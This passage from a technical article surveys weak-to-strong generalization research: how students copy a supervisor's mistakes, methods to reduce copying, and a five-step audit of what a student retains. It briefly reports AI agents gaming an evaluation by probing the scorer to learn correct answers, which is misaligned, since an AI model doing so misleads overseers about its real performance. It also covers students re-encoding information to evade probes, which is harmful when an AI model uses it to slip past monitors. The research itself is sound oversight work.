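Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and its supervisor give the same answer. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the two models agree on more questions than the supervisor gets right, they must give some of the same wrong answers.

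On yes-or-no questions, we can work out how many. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and g their agreement. The share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{g - s}{2(1 - a)}.$$

If the supervisor is 80% accurate, the student is 85% accurate and they agree on 87% of questions, the student repeats 55% of the supervisor's mistakes. It repeats fewer than half only if it is right more often than it agrees with the supervisor.

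Students also learn more of their supervisor's mistakes as training goes on. In the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose at first and then fell before they had seen all the training data once. The students were learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples, whereas in the usual kind of overfitting a model memorizes examples that it sees repeatedly. Weak labels were also a poor guide to when to stop training. On language tasks, using true labels to decide gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than using weak labels.

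Burns and colleagues reduced the problem with a confidence loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S, W) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(S, \hat S).$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and Ŝ is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. This is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer. Suppose the grader accepts a confident but wrong proof that the student considers invalid. With α at 0.75, the student's target falls from 1 to 0.25, which is on the "invalid" side. But if the student has already switched to "valid", the target is 1 and the extra term reinforces the mistake.

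On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly by making students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In the few settings where it worked best, student-supervisor agreement fell below the student's accuracy, so by the formula above those students repeated fewer than half of the mistakes.

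Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

This advantage disappeared when the mistakes were easy to copy. In one test, Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in every prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. In another, they made synthetic labels that were as accurate as a real supervisor's but wrong on the longest prompts, and the student learned these errors much faster than the real supervisor's. A future model that can easily predict what people will say might behave more like the students in these tests.

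### What the mistakes cost

A student can repeat a supervisor's mistake without having copied it, since a hard question can mislead both models. Goel and colleagues also trained a copy of each student on true labels, which allows a better estimate of copying. On the questions that the supervisor got wrong and this copy got right, the weakly trained students were right 71.9% of the time. The weak labels may have caused the other 28% of answers, which were wrong, and this corresponds to a spuriousness score of 0.28. A second copy trained on true labels would probably have missed some of those questions too. On the other hand, these students trained with the confidence loss, and they might have copied more with ordinary fine-tuning.

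The table compares this experiment with two students from the trust-filtering experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues. Both learned from weak labels on randomly chosen, unfiltered examples.

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, weak labels | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, average of 12 pairs | 79.2% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| OLMo 2, 1 and 13 billion parameters | 43.1% | 74.7% | 81.2% |
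| Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 billion parameters | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.0% |

Students would gain about 4 points in the first case, 6.5 in the second and 1 in the third if they matched students trained on true labels. The small Qwen3 supervisor was wrong on almost half of the test questions, but its student scored within a point of the student trained on true labels, so there is almost no gap for a penalty to close.

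PGR can make weak supervision look more useful than it is. The larger OLMo model scored 73.8% before fine-tuning, so it would have had a PGR of 0.81 without learning anything from its supervisor.

There is much more room for improvement in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where Burns and colleagues' students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Imitation may not explain all of the shortfall, but the students' agreement with their supervisors was high there too.

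### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student outperformed its supervisor on each of the other 21.

Attempts to improve on this mostly failed:

- Relabeling the training data with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy, twice in a row, did not consistently help.
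- The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.
- A loss that penalized uncertain answers, and one that skipped examples on which the student was already confident, were not convincingly better either.
- Probes trained on the strong model's activations and the weak labels did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training on many datasets. This was true whether EleutherAI used the probes' answers directly, trained the student on them or used them to drop the 10% of labels they most disagreed with.

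EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, a penalty would add little. But other experiments with students of similar size found room for improvement. Goel and colleagues' students scored almost 4 points below students trained on true labels on the same kinds of tasks, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues nearly closed the larger OLMo model's gap just by choosing better labels. EleutherAI's filters had no trusted labels to learn from, which may explain why they failed. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models, since Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

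### When a student can't fit the mistakes

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can fit its supervisor's labels fairly well and still correct them. Suppose the supervisor is a proof grader that accepts a wrong proof written in confident prose but rejects the same argument rewritten clumsily. A student that judges only the argument has to give both versions the same verdict. Either verdict matches one of the two labels, so copying the grader's mistake doesn't improve the student's fit to the training labels.

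The theorem turns this into a bound. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate on one class, such as the invalid proofs. Two inputs are neighbors if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other. Take any large enough set of correctly labeled proofs that the student also judges correctly. The number c, called the expansion, measures how many of the mislabeled proofs are neighbors of that set. At c = 0.8, a set with half of the correctly labeled proofs has neighbors among at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. For a student that gives neighbors the same verdict and doesn't disagree with its supervisor too often,

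$$\text{error on true labels} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the supervisor} + \varepsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

With ε = 0.2 and c = 0.8, the last term is −0.04. A truthful student disagrees with the grader on 20% of proofs, so the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 16%, below the grader's 20%. Such a student also can't imitate the grader perfectly, because if it disagreed on fewer than 4% of proofs, the bound would require its true error rate to be negative.

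Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appears more often, and the student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representations. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. As the theory predicted, the student improved on the rule only for negative reviews, where its error rate was at most 4% in five training runs, compared with 11% for the rule. On positive reviews, its worst error rate was 35%, compared with 33% for the rule.

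A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule exactly, and so would not improve on the supervisor. It is a much simpler model, but it represents the rule's two words directly. The result depends on whether the student can isolate the supervisor's habit, and size is only a rough guide to that.

Still, the protection should eventually weaken as the student grows. A more capable student can easily distinguish polished prose from clumsy prose, so it could accept one version of a proof and reject the other. In the theorem, each percentage point of proofs on which the student's verdict varies between neighbors adds 2ε/(1 − 2ε) points to the bound, or 0.67 points for this grader. If the verdict varies on 6% of proofs, the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

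Theories of simpler models suggest that a large student then needs some other restraint:

- Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear students with a penalty on large weights. A student with more parameters than training examples can outperform its teacher only if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong, and only if the teacher's own penalty was too weak. They also cite a result that students much wider than their teachers need early stopping.
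- *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the number of weak labels can act as the restraint. With too few, the student learns too little of the task, and with too many it absorbs the teacher's noise. The paper cites a large study of language models in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. When the student's width is the tighter limit, more labels help instead.
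- *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that the student should avoid excessive training.

These results fit Burns and colleagues' experiments reasonably well. Their larger students had the capacity to copy more from their supervisors, but they trained briefly on limited data and started with better representations of the task. A penalty would have to improve on these restraints on copying, most of which are easier to apply and require no trusted labels.

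### What students inherit from different supervisors

How much a student gains also depends on how closely its mistakes match the supervisor's before training. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the more similar the two models were, the less the student improved (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the models, but a weaker one remained after controlling for them (r = −0.35).

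If the supervisor makes the same mistakes as the student, its labels provide no evidence against them. The student made these mistakes before it was trained on the weak labels, so stopping it from copying its supervisor wouldn't correct them.

When the student's initial mistakes differ from the supervisor's, what it inherits depends on which of the supervisor's errors it can represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a linear student copies its teacher's error one-to-one in the directions it learns and suppresses it elsewhere, consistent with Li and Cai's result described earlier. Li and Cai also work out what this means for combining several supervisors.

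Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 1, all of which the student can represent, and another has a squared error of 3.25, of which the student can represent only 0.25. Their errors are uncorrelated. Weighting the supervisors to make the combined labels as accurate as possible gives the first 76% of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.60. The best weighting for the student gives the first only 20%, which reduces the inherited error to 0.20. Li and Cai prove that weighting by the supervisors' own errors can be worse than the best choice by an arbitrarily large factor. Similarly, a penalty is needed only for errors that the student can represent.

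In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often produced students worse than their supervisors when the data distribution changed. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several weak models while it trains the student, and it tended to give more weight to the more accurate ones. On data from a different distribution, it outperformed the alternatives by more than 30%.

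### Predicting mistakes in order to correct them

The most successful recent methods try to predict where the supervisor is wrong and use those predictions to improve the labels. One example is the trust function, the small network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to choose weak labels. It takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of an answer as input and predicts whether the answer is correct, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.92 depending on the domain.

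The supervisor's internal state was more useful than its stated answers. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo student:

| Weak labels kept for training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.7% |
| Those in which the supervisor was most confident | 75.1% |
| Those on which two weak models agreed | 76.7% |
| Those that an external reward model scored highest | 78.4% |
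| Those that the trust function scored highest | 80.9% |

Wen and colleagues describe a method that corrects labels instead of dropping them. Their AI agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel, developed it on a dataset of chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the strong model for its preference in several differently worded prompts, before any fine-tuning.
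2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example, based on its confidence, the strong model's preference, how stable that preference is and whether the two agree.
3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference into a probability for each possible answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then repeat the last two steps with the student's improved predictions.

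In the proof-grading example, suppose the grader accepts every valid proof, and accepts one that the strong model gives a 30% chance of being valid. If the proof is polished and the grader accepts 90% of invalid polished proofs, the probability rises only to 32%. If the proof is plainly written and the grader accepts 5% of invalid plain proofs, it rises to 90%. The student therefore learns little from the label where the grader is unreliable.

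This method reached a PGR of 0.78 without any trusted labels, compared with 0.23 for the hand-tuned methods and 0.97 for the agents' best method. The hand tuning took seven days, while the agents took five and cost about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them exploited this, for example by changing single answers to find out which were correct. The result of 0.94 on a mathematics dataset that the agents had not used to develop the method is therefore useful additional evidence.

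Wen and colleagues tested the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, rather than the method that reached 0.97. It improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they only had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first. The result shows how much the method depends on the strong model's opinion. If the strong model shares one of the supervisor's mistakes, the correction will leave that mistake in place.

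Another of the agents' methods keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's representation, favoring those that a probe can predict and that match the labels of similar examples. It would filter the proof grader's labels badly, because "accept polished proofs" is a simple rule that a probe could easily learn. The method still reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat preferences, so the supervisor's mistakes on that task were probably harder for the student to predict than its correct labels.

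An adversary that targets E and a trust function both learn to predict when the supervisor is wrong, but they affect the student in opposite ways. The adversary reads the student's representation and pushes the student to hide the information, which the student can do by re-encoding it. The trust function reads the supervisor's activations before the student starts training, so the student can't interfere with it. However, training still rewards the student for copying any mistakes the trust function misses.

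No one appears to have published a direct test of an adversary or an eraser on a weakly supervised student. Burns and colleagues tried about ten remedies besides those in their main results, including dropout, stronger weight decay and losses designed for noisy labels, and most helped little or not at all. None was an adversary or an eraser, and neither were EleutherAI's interventions. Of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe, the closest to an adversary or an eraser uses contrast-consistent search to find a likely truth direction in the strong model's activations, then gives little weight to weak labels that contradict that direction. This method, which had a PGR of 0.93, uses the representation to choose training examples and removes nothing from it.

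## How to audit what a student still knows about its supervisor

A student can defeat its adversary, or pass through an eraser, and still keep its supervisor's habits. An audit tests the finished student with new probes and new proofs:

1. Train new linear and nonlinear probes to predict the supervisor's label W from the representation H.
2. Compare their scores with how well the true answer Y predicts W on its own.
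3. Measure how well they predict W among proofs with the same true answer.
4. Count how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes.
5. Fine-tune a copy of the student briefly on weak labels and measure how fast the mistakes return.

Only step 1 works without trusted labels. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use equal numbers of valid and invalid proofs and the grader that misjudges 20% of each.

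### Step 1: Train new probes

The training adversary's score is not evidence that the student has lost information about its supervisor, because the student was trained to defeat that adversary. New attackers recovered information that Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries had missed, even with the same architecture and data.

The new probes also need their own data. He et al. fitted each eraser on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Testing on the eraser's own data would have shown little, since LEACE passes a linear test there by design. For proofs, it would make sense to keep all rewordings of one argument in the same group.

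Different kinds of probe can give very different results. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then tried to recover it with other types. On three standard fairness datasets, the type used in training usually extracted the least information. An audit should therefore include probes that differ from the adversary used in training, such as decision trees and larger networks.

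A pass at this step means only that these probes, with this much data, found little.

### Usable information and description length

Ordinary mutual information is a poor measure for an audit because it assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Such a predictor can decrypt any code, so scrambling the grader's verdict inside H would not change the measurement at all. Xu and colleagues instead measure what a stated family of predictors, 𝒱, can extract:

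$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to W) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(W)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(W \mid H)\right].$$

The first term is the lowest loss that the family can reach without seeing H, and the second is the lowest loss with it. The difference is the *usable information*, in bits. If a layer hides W with the XOR trick described earlier, linear predictors can use 0 bits, while a small neural network can use 1 bit, which is all the information about the verdict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of information but very little usable information.

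Computation can increase usable information, just as decrypting a message makes it easier to read. A linear probe may therefore find nothing at one layer and a clear signal two layers later, so the audit has to cover the later layers too. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information that scores single examples, with a negative score when the predictor would have done better on that example by ignoring the input. An auditor could use these scores to find the proofs on which a student reveals most about its grader.

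Usable information doesn't measure how much data a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Imagine that a sender knows the grader's verdicts and a receiver has only the student's representations. The sender transmits a first block of verdicts at one bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue to the end. The total length in bits is

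$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(w_{t_i+1}, \dots, w_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1}, \dots, h_{t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where the blocks end at examples t₁ to t_S, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code.

Accuracy can miss this difference. Voita and Titov trained two probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. One predicted each word's part of speech, and the other predicted a tag that they had assigned to each word at random. The probe for the random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% compared with 93.7%, but only because it memorized them. Its description length was also longer, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten probe designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

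Encoding 1,000 of the grader's verdicts takes 1,000 bits without any learning and about 722 bits for someone who knows the true answers. If a student's representations allow a code much shorter than 722 bits, they contain information about the grader's mistakes. A long code is harder to interpret, because it shows that an outsider would need many examples to learn to read the information, but the student's own later layers may have learned to read it during training.

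### Step 2: Compare with what the truth reveals

An auditor who compares probe scores for W with 0.5 is using the wrong baseline, because a perfectly truthful student would give a probe an AUROC of 0.80. In a random pair of one proof the grader accepted and one it rejected, the probability is 0.64 that only the accepted proof is valid, 0.04 that only the rejected proof is valid, and 0.32 that both are valid or both are invalid. Ranking the proofs by their true answers, with ties counted as half, therefore gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

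In general, the baseline is

$$0.5 + \frac{|\beta|}{2},$$

where β is the share of accepted proofs that are valid minus the share of rejected proofs that are valid. The grader's accuracy isn't enough to compute it. The earlier grader, which accepts every valid proof and half of the invalid ones in a set that is 60% valid, is also 80% accurate, but its baseline is 0.875.

He and colleagues prove that if H reveals nothing about W beyond what Y reveals, no probe can beat this baseline in the long run. A score reliably above the baseline is therefore evidence of leakage, but a score below it shows very little. In their chest X-ray experiment, the attack on the erased representations stayed below the baseline even though the representations still leaked.

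A score near 0.5 can be a bad sign. In the two-number example, LEACE produces such a score but leaves every mistake readable. In other cases, a score of 0.5 means that the treatment has destroyed information about the true label Y along with the supervisor's label. An auditor can check for this by also training probes for Y.

You can also run a quick check on whether the probes are good enough by using the student's own output to predict W. In the X-ray experiment, the attacker trained to detect chest tubes reached an AUROC of 0.804 after LEACE. The score of a neural network trained only to detect collapsed lungs predicted the tubes better, with an AUROC of 0.880, so the attacker had clearly missed some information.

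### Step 3: Measure leakage within each true answer

The direct way to exclude what the truth reveals is to compare only proofs with the same true answer. For each value y of the true answer, let a_y and r_y be the numbers of test proofs that the grader accepted and rejected, and let AUROC_y be the probe's score on those proofs. He and colleagues' conditional AUROC is the weighted average

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{a_1 r_1\,\text{AUROC}_1 + a_0 r_0\,\text{AUROC}_0}{a_1 r_1 + a_0 r_0}.$$

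If H adds no information about W beyond Y, this average is 0.5 apart from chance variation. But it can also be 0.5 when H reveals W, for example if H contains only the error indicator E. E = 1 means that the grader rejected the proof if it is valid, and accepted it if it is invalid. A probe that uses the same direction for both groups scores 0 in one and 1 in the other, so its average is 0.5 even though W is perfectly readable in each. He and colleagues recommend reporting the score for each group and using nonlinear attackers. Training a separate probe for each true answer also solves the problem.

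The same measurement is possible in bits. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline together with the representation, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in performance is what the representation adds. They used this method to study where language models keep grammatical information, with simple word embeddings as the baseline. The usual method subtracts the score of a probe trained on the baseline alone from that of a probe trained on the representation alone. In ELMo, it showed information about parts of speech falling from 0.20 bits to 0.16 between two layers. With conditional probing, the fall was only from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word embeddings already provided. In an audit of a student, the baseline would be Y, and H could add at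 most 0.72 bits.

Chance is one reason a student that has copied nothing can have a conditional score above 0.5. In a set of 300 trusted test proofs, the grader misjudged only 30 valid and 30 invalid ones, so the score can easily be off by 0.08. To see how high chance alone can push the score, an auditor can shuffle the grader's labels among proofs with the same true answer and repeat the measurement. In the X-ray experiment, He and colleagues used a test of this kind and treated scores up to 0.578 as possible noise.

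A student's information about its supervisor can also come from pretraining. A language model probably represents how polished a proof sounds before it has seen any of the grader's labels, and polish predicts the grader's mistakes. Comparing the student with a copy of the same model trained on true answers shows how much of this information would be there without the grader's labels.

### When the auditor also controls for difficulty

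A binary Y makes step 3 easy because it splits the proofs into two groups. An auditor may also want to control for a continuous quantity, such as each proof's difficulty, so that a student isn't blamed for knowing which proofs are hard. This is much more difficult. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) study tests of whether two variables are independent given a continuous third variable. Suppose that such a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the true relationship among the variables. They prove that it also detects a real leak at most 5% of the time, whatever the leak and the sample size.

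Intuitively, no two proofs have exactly the same difficulty, so a complicated enough dependence on difficulty could explain any pattern in the data. The theorem doesn't apply when the third variable takes only a few values, as Y does. Sorting difficulty into a few levels formally avoids the theorem, but proofs at the same level still differ in difficulty, and the test could mistake those differences for a leak.

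The solution is to assume something about how the variables depend on difficulty. Shah and Peters propose predicting each variable from difficulty and testing whether the prediction errors are correlated. For a student, the variables would be its output S and the grader's label W. The test is reliable if the predictions approach the true averages at each level of difficulty quickly enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n for n proofs. With 10,000 proofs, each mean squared error should be well below about 0.01. The test detects only correlation, so it can miss other kinds of dependence.

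### Step 4: Count repeated mistakes

Probes can't show whether the student acts on what they find. The most direct evidence is what it does on new proofs that the grader got wrong. On a yes-or-no question, however, there is only one wrong answer, so a student that makes its own mistake on such a proof automatically agrees with the grader. Two comparisons help to separate copying from coincidence:

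- the student's error rate on proofs that the grader judged correctly
- the error rate of a copy trained on true answers, on the proofs that the grader misjudged

The second comparison is more informative because some proofs are hard for everyone.

Multiple-choice questions give better evidence, since a student can choose a different wrong answer from its supervisor's. Goel and colleagues measure this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which extends an older measure called error consistency:

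$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

In error consistency, c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent, which is a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s) for accuracies a and s. Error consistency is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete overlap. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each answer. On yes-or-no questions where the models give verdicts without probabilities, the two measures are the same.

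This step also needs fewer trusted labels than training a probe on thousands of dimensions. A sample of 100 of the grader's mistakes is enough to estimate the share that the student repeats to within about 10 percentage points. The lower label requirement is consistent with Li and Cai's theory for linear students, in which the number of trusted labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

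A student that passes the test doesn't copy its supervisor on proofs like the ones tested. But the test needs trusted labels, which are available only where people can establish the truth, so it may leave out the hardest proofs, where imitation would matter most.

### Information that is present but not used

A student can pass step 4 and fail step 3, or the reverse, because a network doesn't use everything that a probe can read from it. To find out what it uses, researchers change the representation and watch the output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, *amnesic probing*, in which researchers erase a property and test whether the model's predictions change.

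Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodability is Not Causality* that the features most aligned with a probe can differ greatly from those that most affect a model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a linear probe that detects truth in its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

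They then deleted equal numbers of features from three groups. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the deletions hadn't simply broken it. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's score the most. An eraser that targets the features a probe uses could likewise improve a student's audit result without changing its answers much.

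Deleting features can change answers without improving accuracy. In a test on 800 statements, deleting the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, and accuracy did not improve. For a student, the auditor should count how many copied mistakes the deletion corrects and how many correct verdicts it reverses, and compare both counts with those from a random deletion of the same size.

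The deletion also needs checking. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness, which is how fully it changes the targeted property, and selectivity, which is how well it leaves other properties alone. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing gets 0 despite being perfectly selective. If the student's answers stay the same after an incomplete deletion, the student may still be using the information that remains.

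### Step 5: See how fast the mistakes return

The relearning experiments showed that fine-tuning can bring back a habit that is hard to detect. The auditor trains a copy of the student on a small number of new weak labels and repeats step 4 at intervals. Any model may easily learn a simple habit from scratch, such as accepting polished proofs, so this test needs a control. A good control is the copy trained on true answers, which has never seen the grader's labels. If the treated student picks up the mistakes much faster than the control, it probably still had most of what it needed to make them.

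If the student agrees with the grader more often, the habit may have returned, or the student may just be accepting more proofs of every kind, including those that the grader rejects. Samanta and colleagues saw a similarly misleading rise in their small autoencoder. One change to the network made the output for a suppressed feature rise again, but it rose more when the feature was absent, and its AUROC for detecting the feature was only 0.159. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor should also test the student on clumsy wrong proofs, which the grader rejects.

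Slow relearning can be misleading too, since a damaged network may be slow to learn anything. Teaching both models an unrelated habit would show whether the treated student learns more slowly in general. Even a student that passes this test could relearn the mistakes with more training on the weak labels, which still contain them.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 2,000 trusted test proofs, half of them valid, and the grader misjudged 400. The developer compares an ordinary student trained on weak labels, a treated student trained on the same labels with a penalty from a linear adversary, and a reference copy trained on true answers. At the end of training, the adversary's AUROC was 0.50.

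| Measurement | Ordinary student | Treated student | Reference copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New linear probe for W, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| New nonlinear probe for W, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Nonlinear probe, conditional AUROC | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Errors on the 1,600 proofs the grader judged correctly | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Errors on the 400 proofs the grader misjudged | 55% | 30% | 15% |
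| The same, after 50 training steps on new weak labels | 56% | 48% | 22% |

The treated student scores lower than the reference copy in the first two rows, but both of its scores are below the baseline of 0.80, so they don't show whether it retains less information about the grader. Its own verdicts match the grader's on 79.6% of proofs, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80 here, so the nonlinear probe, at 0.76, must have missed some of that information.

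The conditional AUROC shows that the treated student still encodes information about its supervisor. The reference copy, trained without any weak labels, scores 0.62 from information about polish and difficulty. The treated student scores 0.70, a larger difference than chance would explain with this many proofs.

The penalty improved the student's behavior. On the proofs that the grader misjudged, the ordinary student's error rate is 40 percentage points higher than the reference copy's, and the treated student's is 15 points higher. Error consistency with the grader falls from 0.51 to 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the reference copy, and accuracy rises from 83.4% to 87.6%.

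After 50 steps on weak labels, the treated student has lost most of that improvement. Its error rate on the misjudged proofs rises by 18 points, compared with 7 for the reference copy, so the penalty probably hid much of the habit instead of removing it. The developer could reasonably prefer the treated student to the ordinary one, but should not train it on this grader's labels again without repeating the audit.
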